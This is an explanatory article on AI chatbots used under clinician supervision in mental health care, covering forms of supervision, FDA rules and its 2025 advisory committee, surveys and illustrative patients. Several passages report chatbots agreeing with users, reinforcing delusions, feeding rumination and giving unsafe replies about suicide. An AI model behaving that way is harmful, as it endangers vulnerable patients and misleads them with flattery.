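# AI chatbots under clinician supervision in patient care

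## What it means for a clinician to supervise a chatbot

Some health services let patients talk to an AI chatbot as part of their treatment while a licensed clinician stays responsible for the care. The chatbot might coach a patient through exercises for anxiety or answer questions about a new medicine. The supervising clinician checks the chatbot's work and can change or stop it. Clinicians supervise chatbots this way in both mental health care and general medicine, but how much they check varies widely. One doctor may approve every piece of advice before the patient sees it, while another looks at a summary once a month.

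In an invented example, a psychiatrist assesses a 34-year-old teacher with an anxiety disorder. He asks about suicidal thoughts, psychosis and drinking, and finds nothing that rules out a chatbot. He prescribes eight weeks with a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour, and sets it not to discuss her medication. She uses it at home, mostly late in the evening. Every Thursday the psychiatrist reads the week's conversations alongside her scores on a symptom questionnaire.

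In the fifth week she types that she can't see the point of going on. The chatbot stops the exercise, gives her a crisis number and alerts the clinician on call, who phones her that night. This handover from chatbot to human because of danger or uncertainty is called escalation. The psychiatrist sees her the next morning, and they agree that she will keep using the chatbot but he will read the conversations daily for a while. At week eight they review her scores and decide whether to continue.

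Most people who use chatbots for their health have no such supervision. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues, 2026), a guide for primary care doctors, includes a vignette about "Ms A", a 27-year-old paralegal who started using a chatbot on a friend's recommendation while she looked for a therapist. Her score on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21, was 16 at the start, 8 at six months and 18 at nine months. During that time she noticed that the chatbot mostly mirrored her own language and sometimes fed her rumination, and she felt more cut off from her peers. She and her doctor didn't discuss her reliance on it until the nine-month visit. Her job also became more stressful over those months, so we can't tell from the vignette whether the chatbot caused the relapse. But a supervising clinician could have read the conversations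 and acted on them well before month nine.

### Language models, therapy chatbots and companions

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) describes large language models as statistical machines that learn patterns in text and generate language that follows them. Small changes in how a patient phrases a question can change the answer, so nobody can review every possible reply in advance.

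A therapy chatbot delivers a psychological treatment for a named condition. Early ones, such as Woebot and Wysa, mainly followed decision trees and rules. Newer ones, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, use a language model to write their replies.

An AI companion, such as Replika, is a chatbot designed for ongoing personal conversation with the same user. It does not have to claim to treat anything, but a lonely or depressed user may rely on it much as a patient relies on a therapist.

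General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT belong to neither group, and people mostly use them. Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed 276 members of the Belgian public who had used a chatbot for their mental health. Of these, 239 had used ChatGPT and 7 had used Replika. None named Woebot or Wysa, perhaps because neither is available in Dutch.

### Why anyone proposes the arrangement

Patients already use AI for health advice without their clinicians. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the previous year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice, 29% about physical health and 16% about mental health. The mental health figure was 28% among adults under 30 and 30% among the uninsured.

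Other surveys found similar shares. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found in June that 34% of 3,488 US adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. West Health (2026), working with the pollster Gallup, put the share at one in four in late 2025. The questions and dates differ, but about a third of US adults is a fair working estimate for 2026.

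Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for help with their mental health, as do almost half of those in severe distress, according to a study reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). The best data on patients come from *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed consecutive psychotherapy outpatients at a German university clinic over six months. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 197 users who answered a further question about crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, and 82 of them found it unhelpful.

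Clinicians often don't know that their patients use chatbots. Of the Belgian respondents, 111 were in psychological treatment when surveyed, and 64% of them had not told their therapist about the chatbot. Respondents were recruited through social media calls, newspaper articles and lectures, so the exact percentage is not very reliable.

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) had a better sample in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, for which they surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 from a national panel. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of those users had told nobody. Only 16.4% of users had told a trusted adult, and since that group included parents and teachers as well as physicians, the share who told a doctor can't be higher. Yet young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental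 health were more likely than others to use a chatbot this way (27.7% did), and many of them had an obvious occasion to mention it.

In an April 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association, 77% of the psychologists who responded said their patients use AI (Scientific American, *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*). The association invited more than 22,000 psychologists and 1,242 answered, so those interested in the subject may be overrepresented. Psychologists can know that some patients use chatbots without knowing which ones do or what the chatbots told them. In *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) call this a clinical blind spot and recommend asking about AI use at intake. Supervision goes further than asking, because the clinician helps choose the chatbot and can see some of what happens in it.

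The second reason is a shortage of clinicians. Ruan, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* that more than a billion people live with a mental disorder and most go without adequate support. In Australia, *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots* describes patients who face high costs and long waits while practitioners struggle to meet demand. KFF polling found that, among people who had used AI for health, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% (38% of those under 30) said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

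Supervising a chatbot can also help a clinician learn how a patient is doing between appointments. A therapist typically sees a patient for an hour a week, and a family doctor may go months between visits. Nadkarni and colleagues note that clinicians usually give the standard suicide risk questionnaires during a visit, which may not be when the patient is most distressed. A patient can write to a chatbot at two in the morning, and if the clinician can read those messages, they will be better informed at the next appointment.

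Two recent papers use these points to argue for combining humans and chatbots, but in different ways. In *The Hybrid Model* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and Dees, a psychology student, expect chatbots to become the first option for most people with mild symptoms. They want human therapists to work with chatbots as "cotherapists" and to treat more of the severe illness, because they consider chatbots dangerous for people who are suicidal or psychotic. Ruan and colleagues oppose autonomous AI therapists altogether. In their model, the AI prepares material for the clinician and sends alerts to a human professional, and the clinician keeps final authority over every clinical decision.

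Frances and Dees write that a human and a chatbot together will be much safer and more effective than either alone, but they cite no trial that compares the three. Their claim may be wrong for some patients. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, a collection of expert answers to policy questions, Greely says he can't rule out that AI might sometimes work better without "potentially interfering humans". He still puts the burden of proof on those promoting the AI.

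Privacy is the more practical difficulty. In a KFF survey, 36% of people who used AI for health information said that feeling more comfortable looking things up privately was a major reason. A patient who knows that a psychiatrist reads the transcripts may write less, or may also use ChatGPT unsupervised. Kahlon and colleagues mention an interviewee who began to self-censor after seeing a chatbot's safety messages, and a human reader could easily have the same effect. Supervised chatbots will therefore probably show clinicians more of what patients ask AI, but not all of it, and clinicians would still need to ask what else the patient is using.

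### Four forms of supervision

"Supervised" can describe very different amounts of clinician control. The clearest way to sort these arrangements is by when the clinician acts, because that determines what the clinician can still prevent.

| Form | When the clinician acts | What the clinician can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | After the chatbot drafts the advice, before the patient sees it | Any error in the advice that the clinician notices |
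| Live observation | During the conversation | Further bad replies, and sometimes the patient's acting on the last one |
| Review afterwards | Hours to weeks after the patient has read the replies | A repeat of the error, and some of its later consequences |
| Preset limits | Before the first conversation | The kinds of advice that the clinician foresaw and ruled out |

Suppose a man who has missed three days of his blood pressure tablets asks a chatbot at eleven at night whether to take all the missed doses now. The chatbot drafts a reply telling him to take them all, which could lower his blood pressure dangerously.

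Under approval before release, no individual medical advice reaches the patient until a clinician has authorised it. The chatbot's draft waits in a queue until a doctor reads and corrects it, so the patient never sees the mistakes the doctor catches. But if the patient writes at eleven at night and the doctor gets to the queue at eight the next morning, the patient has had nine hours to decide for himself what to do.

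Under live observation, a nurse watches the conversation on a screen and can interrupt. Unless the software delays each reply, she reads it at the same time as the patient. She can tell him not to take the tablets, probably before he does, but he will already have read the reply. Live observation also requires someone to be on duty when patients use the chatbot late at night.

If the doctor reviews conversations afterwards, he finds the exchange the next day or the next week. He can phone the man, check his blood pressure and report the fault to the developer, but it is too late to prevent the dose. Review works better against harm that builds up slowly, such as Ms A's growing dependence and rumination, where someone reading her conversations in month seven could have changed what happened.

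With preset limits, the prescriber has decided weeks earlier what the chatbot may say. She might have barred it from giving any advice on doses, or given it one fixed instruction for missed tablets. If the software keeps to those limits, it never sends the wrong draft, even when nobody is on duty. But the limits cover only the questions she thought of. If the man asks instead about a cold remedy that raises blood pressure, and her limits don't mention cold remedies, they don't protect him.

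Services can combine these forms. The teacher's psychiatrist used both preset limits (no talk of medication) and review afterwards (the Thursday reading). Escalation can accompany any of the four, and it matters most when no clinician is watching, because the software then has to detect danger by itself.

This field often uses two phrases from the engineering of automated systems. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot complete an action without that person's decision, and "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. A clinician who approves each piece of advice before release is in the loop, and one who observes live is on the loop. The other two forms of supervision fit neither phrase well. A doctor who reads transcripts days later has no part in the replies, although he does decide whether the treatment continues. A prescriber who sets limits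 makes her decision before the chatbot starts advising patients. When a company says its product keeps a human in the loop, it helps to ask which decision the human makes and when.

### A definition and three hard cases

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences uses "in the loop" more broadly than engineers do. If a language model is intended as therapy, the human in the loop is a licensed clinician responsible for prescribing it, "monitoring its effectiveness, and managing adverse events". Without such a clinician, the model would resemble an "over-the-counter" therapy, and the Academy notes that some chatbots are effectively over-the-counter already, without formal approval or rigorous testing. A chatbot that functions mainly as a friend or companion might need much less oversight, though safety concerns would remain.

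This definition is sensible, mainly because it covers the whole course of treatment. It doesn't require the clinician to approve individual messages, so all four forms of supervision can satisfy it. It assigns every duty to one clinician, though in a larger service the prescriber and the supervising clinician may be different people. Problems arise with arrangements that only superficially resemble supervision.

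Suppose a doctor recommends an app and nobody reads the transcripts. Whether the recommendation amounts to a prescription is a separate and partly legal question. The doctor can still monitor effectiveness, because a symptom questionnaire at each visit will show whether the patient is getting better. But this arrangement fails to catch adverse events promptly. Ms A's scores looked good at six months, and the trouble that followed was in her conversations with the chatbot. A doctor who relies on scores finds out about such trouble only at the next visit. The German figures suggest that this is a common problem, given how many patients had taken a crisis to a chatbot and come away without help. The arrangement could meet the definition of supervision if the app escalated dangerous conversations to the practice and someone there answered. Otherwise nobody is supervising the chatbot, even though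 the doctor is following up the patient.

A chatbot that ends every answer with "ask your doctor" isn't under clinician supervision. Nobody has prescribed it or monitors it, and the reminder leaves patients to arrange the supervision themselves, which many don't do. In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health went on to see a doctor or other provider about it, and 42% of those who had used it for mental health saw a mental health professional. The poll didn't test whether a reminder raises those numbers. Users who had turned to AI because they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment may have no doctor to ask. Patients who do see a doctor may not mention the chatbot, in which case the doctor can't correct what it said. The reminder would give patients a route to supervision if it came with a button that sent the conversation to a named clinician who had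 agreed to reply.

The hardest case is the clinician who approves hundreds of messages without reading them. The patient receives whatever the chatbot wrote, and is arguably worse off than someone using ChatGPT alone, because he believes a doctor has checked it. Yet this is formally the strictest of the four forms of supervision, since a licensed professional authorises every message, and a casual auditor would find nothing wrong with the records.

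Even a diligent clinician may accept a chatbot's drafts without checking them enough. A clinician who reviews 300 messages in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, with no breaks and no other work, and after finding the last 200 drafts acceptable has little reason to expect a problem in the next one. Barron discusses this tendency, known as automation bias, in the Academy's collection. Ruan and colleagues also warn that verifying AI output must not become a burden that takes clinicians away from patients.

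The Academy's definition doesn't settle this clinician's case, because it lists duties without requiring that the clinician have the time and information to carry them out. A usable test would require the clinician to see enough of the chatbot's work to notice a mistake, early enough to act on it, and with enough time to think about each patient. Services could check some of this in their own logs, for instance by measuring how long each approval takes and how often the clinician changes a draft. A clinician who has approved ten thousand drafts without changing any may not be reading them, although the chatbot could also be extraordinarily good.

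### Older models of supervision

Health care had ways of supervising at a distance long before chatbots. In a number of US states, a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe) works under an agreement with a physician, who takes questions and may review a portion of the charts. The physician doesn't see every patient, which is acceptable because the nurse practitioner is trained and licensed, answers for her own mistakes, and can usually tell when a case is beyond her. A chatbot has no licence, and Nadkarni and colleagues note that most AI tools neither take on nor can fulfil a professional's duties to assess risk, escalate cases and maintain continuity of care. A physician who reads one chart in ten relies on the nurse practitioner to flag problems in the other nine, and relying on a chatbot in the same way would require evidence that it can do this.

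Therapist-guided online therapy is a closer comparison. The patient works through written CBT modules at home, and a therapist reads the completed exercises and writes back, often about once a week. This takes much less of the therapist's time than weekly sessions would, and supporters of supervised chatbots hope for the same saving. But the modules are the same for every patient and were checked before anyone used them, so the therapist only has to monitor the patient. The same was true of older, scripted chatbots. A chatbot that runs on a language model keeps writing new text for each patient, so its supervisor has to monitor both the patient and the text. Jacobson, who worked on the Therabot trial, writes in the Academy's collection that the main drawback of human oversight is the cost of maintaining it.

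## Who decides which patients are given a chatbot

In the earlier example, other people had narrowed the psychiatrist's options before he chose a chatbot for the teacher. A regulator decides for which patients a company may offer its chatbot as a treatment. A hospital or clinic then chooses a product and arranges for someone to answer its alerts. The prescriber judges whether the product suits a particular patient, who then agrees or declines to use it.

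In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of software depends on what the company intends it to do. According to the FDA's background paper for its advisers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, but not if it is meant only to encourage a healthy lifestyle. An app that offers to ease everyday stress can therefore skip FDA review, while a nearly identical app that offers to treat an anxiety disorder can't. Most mental health apps in the app stores are wellness apps that the FDA has never reviewed. The agency also has little authority over individual doctors, who can legally prescribe an authorised device to patients outside the group it was meant for.

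A health system's choice of product largely determines what the prescriber sees later, because some products give the doctor a dashboard and others send nothing back. It can also determine who selects the patients. Limbic, a London company whose AI voice agent delivers therapy by telephone, invites US medical practices to refer patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. The company also offers to find those patients, according to its *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO*. It has set up its own medical group and employs the supervising clinicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. One company may therefore find a patient, treat her and decide whether she should continue. This could work well, since clinicians who know the product are probably good at spotting people it doesn't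 suit. But a referring practice should ask who assesses the patients and how often that person turns someone away.

To give informed consent, a patient should know that she will be talking to software, who will read what she writes, and what happens if she mentions suicide. She should also know what care she will be offered if she declines. If declining means a six-month wait, her consent is not entirely free.

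### What a prescription requires

Under US law, a device needs a prescription if its potential for harm, a difficult method of use, or the need for other care alongside it makes it unsafe to use without a licensed practitioner's supervision. 21 CFR 801.109 exempts prescription devices from the usual requirement to include directions that a layperson can follow, but the company may supply them only to a licensed practitioner or on that practitioner's order. The company must also tell practitioners about the device's uses, hazards and contraindications (conditions that rule a patient out). State law determines which professions can write the order, so a psychologist might be able to prescribe a chatbot in one state but not in another.

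The rule does not require the prescriber to read any of the conversations afterwards. A prescription controls how treatment starts, and any later supervision depends on the product and the clinic.

The FDA had applied this rule to psychiatric software for years before it considered chatbots. By November 2025 it had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI, and they typically required a prescription. An early one was reSET, a twelve-week course of CBT for adults with substance use disorders who were already in outpatient treatment under a clinician. For devices of this type, the company must supply clinical data that describe a validated form of behavioural therapy and show that the software delivers it. The company must also test the software and analyse its hazards.

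In March 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a six-week app for major depression, after comparing it with reSET (FDA, 2024). Rejoyn consists of 18 memory exercises with pictures of emotional faces and 18 short CBT lessons. It is for adults aged 22 and over who take an antidepressant, and is used in addition to clinician-managed care. Unlike reSET, Rejoyn has no portal for the doctors who prescribe it. The app doesn't monitor symptoms and can't send the prescriber a warning.

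The main Rejoyn trial randomised 386 people to the app or a sham version. Staff saw or phoned every participant weekly during the six weeks of treatment and contacted those who missed sessions. An ordinary prescription doesn't guarantee any of that contact, so a prescriber who wants patients to be as safe as the trial participants has to arrange follow-up separately.

Later products followed much the same pattern. Motivista, which the FDA cleared in July 2026 for some symptoms of schizophrenia, also supplements clinician-managed outpatient care. According to Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, MamaLift Plus gives the clinician a dashboard of the patient's use, mood and sleep. Innolitics lists severe untreated depression and a risk of self-harm among the contraindications for Stanza, which treats fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. These products are typically for patients with a named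 diagnosis and a clinician already in charge of their care. They also deliver largely prepared content, unlike a chatbot that writes its own replies.

### The committee meeting of November 2025

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice is not binding, about a hypothetical chatbot for treating depression. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the product and a hypothetical patient. A doctor has diagnosed the patient with major depressive disorder, and growing stress now sometimes makes the patient tearful. The patient has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software. The doctor prescribes the chatbot, which uses a large language model to imitate conversation with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home. It is for adults aged 22 and over who are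 not in therapy.

This went further than Rejoyn. The chatbot was a "standalone" treatment, so the patient need not be taking an antidepressant or seeing anyone regularly.

Committee members thought chatbots could help patients start treatment earlier, including in rural areas with few therapists. The software could also track patients' response, identify those who needed more help, direct people to crisis lines, and adapt treatment to their preferences. Thomas Maddox, who runs a healthcare innovation laboratory in St. Louis, pointed out that nobody routinely collects detailed data on what happens in ordinary counselling sessions. Chatbot records could help researchers find out what works, according to *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025).

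According to the signed minutes, FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), committee members worried that the chatbot would miss or misread signs of harm, invent unsafe advice, or perform differently after an update. A bias in a chatbot affects everyone who uses it, not just one therapist's patients. Members also raised concerns about privacy, commercial incentives, dependence, and the difficulty of serving people with poor literacy, limited English or no suitable phone.

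To reduce these risks, members wanted a clinician to fully evaluate the patient before prescribing, and to check for substance use and metabolic conditions that can contribute to psychiatric symptoms. Patient and clinician should agree in advance what to do if symptoms get worse. Members also discussed a single button for reaching human help, and reminders of what the chatbot is for and how long treatment should last.

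The committee wanted trials to compare chatbots with something better than a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so such a trial can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of attention and hope. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, suggested comparing the chatbot with a drug, a walk or a chat with a bot about something non-medical. Members wanted trials to admit patients like those in ordinary practice and to measure daily functioning as well as scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. They also wanted developers to report how often the system missed a danger. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), a law firm's account, adds that testing should begin under clinician supervision and move to partly autonomous use only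 if the results justify it.

Members wanted the label to state that the therapist is software, who may prescribe it, which patients it is for and what its limits are. They also wanted it to cover privacy, cost, crisis help and the danger of overuse, and to explain how the company showed that the treatment works. Several wanted it to describe the underlying language model.

Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist at Baylor College of Medicine, wanted regular reports from both the app and the patient. He said he would feel responsible for the outcome because "I'm the one who wrote the prescription". Rejoyn would not meet his request because it sends no reports to the prescriber.

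The FDA then asked about three over-the-counter versions, which patients could get without a prescriber. The committee acknowledged that each could widen access but considered all three significantly riskier than the prescription version.

The smallest change was to sell the chatbot without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis of major depression. Members would consider this only for mild cases and only if the evidence was as strong as for supervised use. The software would need a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis and stop other people from using the account. Members also wanted independent investigators to run the trials. Ray Dorsey, of the Atria Health and Research Institute, asked for years of safety data from thousands of people, because hundreds of thousands might use the product.

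In the next version, the chatbot would diagnose depression as well as treat it, with no clinician involved. A clinician who suspects a thyroid problem is causing someone's low mood can order a blood test, while a chatbot can only ask questions. The committee thought current AI systems could not reliably rule out other conditions, judge severity or detect suicidality. It wanted extensive randomised trials, close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, and software that would stop or call in a human when a diagnosis was uncertain.

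The last version would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. The committee considered this version the riskiest, because each added condition gives the software more ways to mistake one illness for another. The committee asked for layered assessments, validated biological or behavioural markers and long-term research. Members also feared that poorer communities would get chatbots while richer ones kept their therapists.

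The committee's detailed advice on labels concerned the prescription version. Labels may be a weak safeguard for an over-the-counter version. Diana Zuckerman, head of the National Center for Health Research, said in the public session that she doubted patients who avoid therapy would heed a warning.

**Patients aged 21 and under.** The FDA's advisers changed their advice when the agency's final question asked about a prescription chatbot for children and adolescents, a group in which it included everyone up to 21. They agreed that young people badly need better access to care, and that a chatbot could teach coping skills to those kept from care by stigma or their parents' objections. But they were concerned about developing brains, uneven maturity, complicated relationships with caregivers and the known harms of heavy screen use.

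Committee members asked for large controlled trials in young patients, designed with child psychiatrists, and for different versions to suit patients at different stages of development. They said clinicians should oversee use continuously and receive the data. Members also discussed limits on screen time, special training for prescribers, and education for patients and families. They were strongly uncomfortable with any over-the-counter version. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said the committee was so concerned "that we don't know what to say".

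### What the FDA has allowed since

The FDA still has not authorised a generative AI device for any mental health condition. The director of its device centre told the committee that none of the more than 1,200 AI devices it had authorised was of that kind. In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) found none among the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list as of 29 September 2026. Outside mental health, the agency has cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app in which a language model talks to patients.

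The background paper went further and stated that none of the AI devices was for mental health uses. This seems wrong, because the background paper's definition of mental illness includes autism, and Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, counted six AI aids for diagnosing autism on the FDA's list.

Formal rules are still some way off. Planned guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments has no publication date. In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general (FDA, 2026), and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that it drew hundreds of comments. In Britain, the medicines regulator and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) opened a testing programme for mental health AI on 23 November (*MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme*, Business Quarter, 2026).

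Some American patients can get a therapy chatbot through a pilot scheme described in the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. The agency can let selected companies offer devices it has not authorised within a particular Medicare payment programme. The device must accompany clinician-supervised outpatient treatment and must not present a potential for serious risk. The FDA expects companies to collect data and apply for authorisation later. Companies may also ask it not to enforce its research rules on informed consent and ethics review, but clinicians still need a patient's ordinary consent to treatment.

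By 21 August 2026, the FDA had admitted four companies to its digital device pilot, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. Two of them have products that treat depression and anxiety. One product is Limbic's Unpacked, a service that uses generative AI, and Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) lists the patients it excludes. The other is an app from SonderMind, and MedTech Dive lists the patients that app excludes.

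| Product | Intended patients | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| reSET | Adults 18 and over with a substance use disorder, in supervised outpatient treatment | Opioid replacement therapy; alcohol as the only problem; opioids as the main problem |
| Rejoyn | Adults 22 and over with major depression, in clinician-managed care | Patients not taking an antidepressant |
| The FDA's hypothetical chatbot | Adults 22 and over with major depression | Patients already in therapy |
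| SonderMind's app | Adults 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety, alongside therapy or medication | Suicidality, mania, psychosis, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) |
| Limbic's Unpacked | Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety | Suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia, eating disorders, frailty over the age of 80 |

Innolitics interprets Limbic's long list of exclusions as a deliberate way to keep the product's risk low. If so, the case for giving patients Unpacked depends heavily on selecting them accurately. A suicidal man whom the assessment fails to screen out would be using a product whose safety case depends on excluding people like him.

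### The argument for prescription-only access

The argument for requiring a prescription is that a chatbot's suitability depends on the patient's diagnosis, its severity and the risk of suicide. Clinicians can judge these factors, but chatbots can't yet. If people who want a chatbot will go through a clinician to get one, a prescription rule will steer chatbots to suitable patients and away from others.

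The claim about suitability is plausible, although it rests more on clinical reasoning than on trials. Language models tend to agree with their users, which is a nuisance for someone with mild depression and could be dangerous for someone with delusions. Two researchers told the committee that models can reinforce delusions and give unsafe replies to prompts about suicide. SonderMind and Limbic both exclude suicidal and psychotic patients, but they differ on other conditions. For example, only SonderMind's published list includes PTSD.

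Jacobson, the Therabot researcher, warned the committee against rigid rules that tie a chatbot to one diagnosis or allow it only on prescription. Many patients have several conditions, so a chatbot licensed only for depression might be unavailable to a depressed patient who also has panic attacks. Severity and suicide risk may still matter despite this argument, and Jacobson also wants crisis pathways and human oversight.

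Clinicians can't always judge whether a chatbot suits a patient. Goodman told the committee that even experienced clinicians find depression hard to diagnose. According to a comment in NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, England's talking therapy services often mistake obsessive-compulsive disorder, panic disorder and PTSD for depression or general anxiety. A prescription won't protect the patient much if a hurried doctor has misdiagnosed the problem.

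Newer evidence shows that AI has become good at running therapy sessions, which is a different skill from deciding who should have them. Innolitics describes a randomised study that Limbic published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. In it, 227 volunteers with concerns such as low mood or worry each had one session with a human CBT therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's system of checks. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had led each session. Limbic's system averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapist competence, against 3.2 for the ordinary models, and also scored higher than the human therapists. But the volunteers had reported no risk of harming themselves, and the study didn't measure whether anyone got better.

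Limbic's results for detecting danger are less impressive. Its detector for messages that suggest suicidal thoughts or abuse of others had an F1 score of 0.69, from a dataset of 2,626 messages. F1 combines recall, the share of dangerous messages that the detector catches, with precision, the share of its alerts that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector that catches 69% of dangerous messages and is right in 69% of its alerts has an F1 score of 0.69. A detector that catches 95% but is right in only 54% of its alerts has the same score, although it is much safer for patients and more tiring for staff. The test also concerned single messages, while a prescriber has to judge a person's risk over the coming weeks.

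Limbic built some of its checks on Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and newer models may do much better. AI can also help with selection without making the decision, for instance by taking a history before the appointment. For now, it is reasonable to claim that chatbots can't select patients by themselves, mainly because developers haven't shown that they can, though a good trial could show otherwise.

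The assumption that patients will go through a clinician is the weakest part of the argument. KFF's polling found that some people turn to AI because they can't easily see a clinician. Steptoe, a law firm, cites OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Illinois and Rhode Island have banned AI therapy, but residents can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot about their distress. A prescription rule therefore makes the tested product harder to get than the untested one. Jacobson, who has an interest in the rules because he develops products they would cover, made a similar point when he urged the FDA to take account of existing unregulated use.

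Over-the-counter sale wouldn't necessarily solve this. People who are happy with ChatGPT might not switch to an authorised product, especially one that costs money. Those who did switch would depend on the software to detect that they were unsuitable for it.

The shortage of clinicians also affects prescribing less than therapy. If an assessment takes 45 minutes and a course of therapy takes twelve one-hour sessions, a clinician could assess 16 patients in the time it takes to treat one. Follow-up would reduce that number, but family doctors and nurse practitioners could share the work. The argument is good enough to justify requiring a clinician's assessment for now, particularly for moderate or severe depression. Health systems that adopt the rule should make the assessment quick and cheap, or many patients will go elsewhere.

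### Three patients

**An adult with mild depression on a waiting list.** A 29-year-old man scores 8 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, in the mild range, and faces a four-month wait for therapy. His family doctor finds no suicidal thoughts, past mania, psychosis or heavy drinking, and his blood tests are normal. The committee was most comfortable with patients like him, but none of the products in the table fits him. He takes no antidepressant, so he can't have Rejoyn. SonderMind's app is for moderate illness, and he is too young for Medicare.

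Doctors can advise patients on chatbots that the FDA hasn't authorised. *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a guide in *The Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, recommends them only as an addition to professional care, for low-risk tasks such as practising skills and tracking symptoms. It advises doctors to check the evidence and the privacy policy, and to record their discussion with the patient in the notes. The guide reports short-term benefits for depression and anxiety, most clearly after eight weeks, but one meta-analysis found little effect three months later.

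Trials that compare chatbots with waiting lists are more useful for this patient than for most, because his alternative is a waiting list. A reasonable plan would be to give him a chatbot for eight weeks, with an appointment at week four. He should keep his place on the waiting list, since an improved score at week eight may not last.

A 41-year-old woman thought about killing herself three weeks ago but has no such thoughts today. She would like a chatbot because she can't face talking to a stranger. Limbic excludes "suicidal ideation", SonderMind excludes "suicidality", and the journal's guide warns against chatbots for people with "active thoughts of suicide". These phrases don't specify how recent the thoughts must be. Since such thoughts often return, her doctor should treat three weeks as recent and arrange human care, with a written safety plan and an early follow-up call.

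The doctor should also ask whether she already uses a chatbot, because declining to prescribe one won't stop her from taking her next crisis to a general-purpose chatbot, as many of the German outpatients had done. A chatbot monitored as closely as in the Therabot trial, where staff reviewed all the messages and stepped in when necessary, might be safer for her than an unmonitored one. That possibility is a reason to run a closely monitored trial with patients like her before a clinic offers the chatbot routinely.

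Her case also matters for the man on the waiting list, who could develop suicidal thoughts in week six after passing every check in week one. If he fills in his PHQ-9 in an app at midnight, its question about self-harm is useful only if somebody sees his answer soon.

A 16-year-old girl with moderate depression has refused antidepressants and asks her doctor for a chatbot. According to a trial protocol from Limbix Health, which tested a digital treatment for depressed teenagers, half of adolescents decline antidepressants, and many primary care doctors lack the time and training to provide psychotherapy.

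Rejoyn and SonderMind's app are both for patients aged 22 and over. Age alone doesn't rule out prescription software, because the FDA authorised EndeavorRx in 2020 for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. But EndeavorRx isn't a chatbot, and its evidence doesn't cover depression. Chevon Rariy, a committee member, said there were no data on this kind of chatbot in children. The doctor should refer the girl to a specialist and not prescribe an adult product in the meantime.

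She may well be using a chatbot already without having told anyone, like many of the young people McBain and colleagues surveyed. Her doctor should ask her about this in private, without threatening to take her phone away. If a suitable product appears, consent will be complicated. The committee wanted families to learn about the treatment but also saw chatbots as a way to help teenagers whose parents resist care. State laws differ on whether a 16-year-old can consent to mental health treatment without a parent.

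The age limit is also crude at the upper end. The FDA puts a 21-year-old in the same category as a ten-year-old, even though reSET was available to patients from the age of 18. The committee preferred separate designs for each stage of development, which makes more sense than a single cut-off at 22 but would require several sets of trials.

### Missing evidence on who benefits

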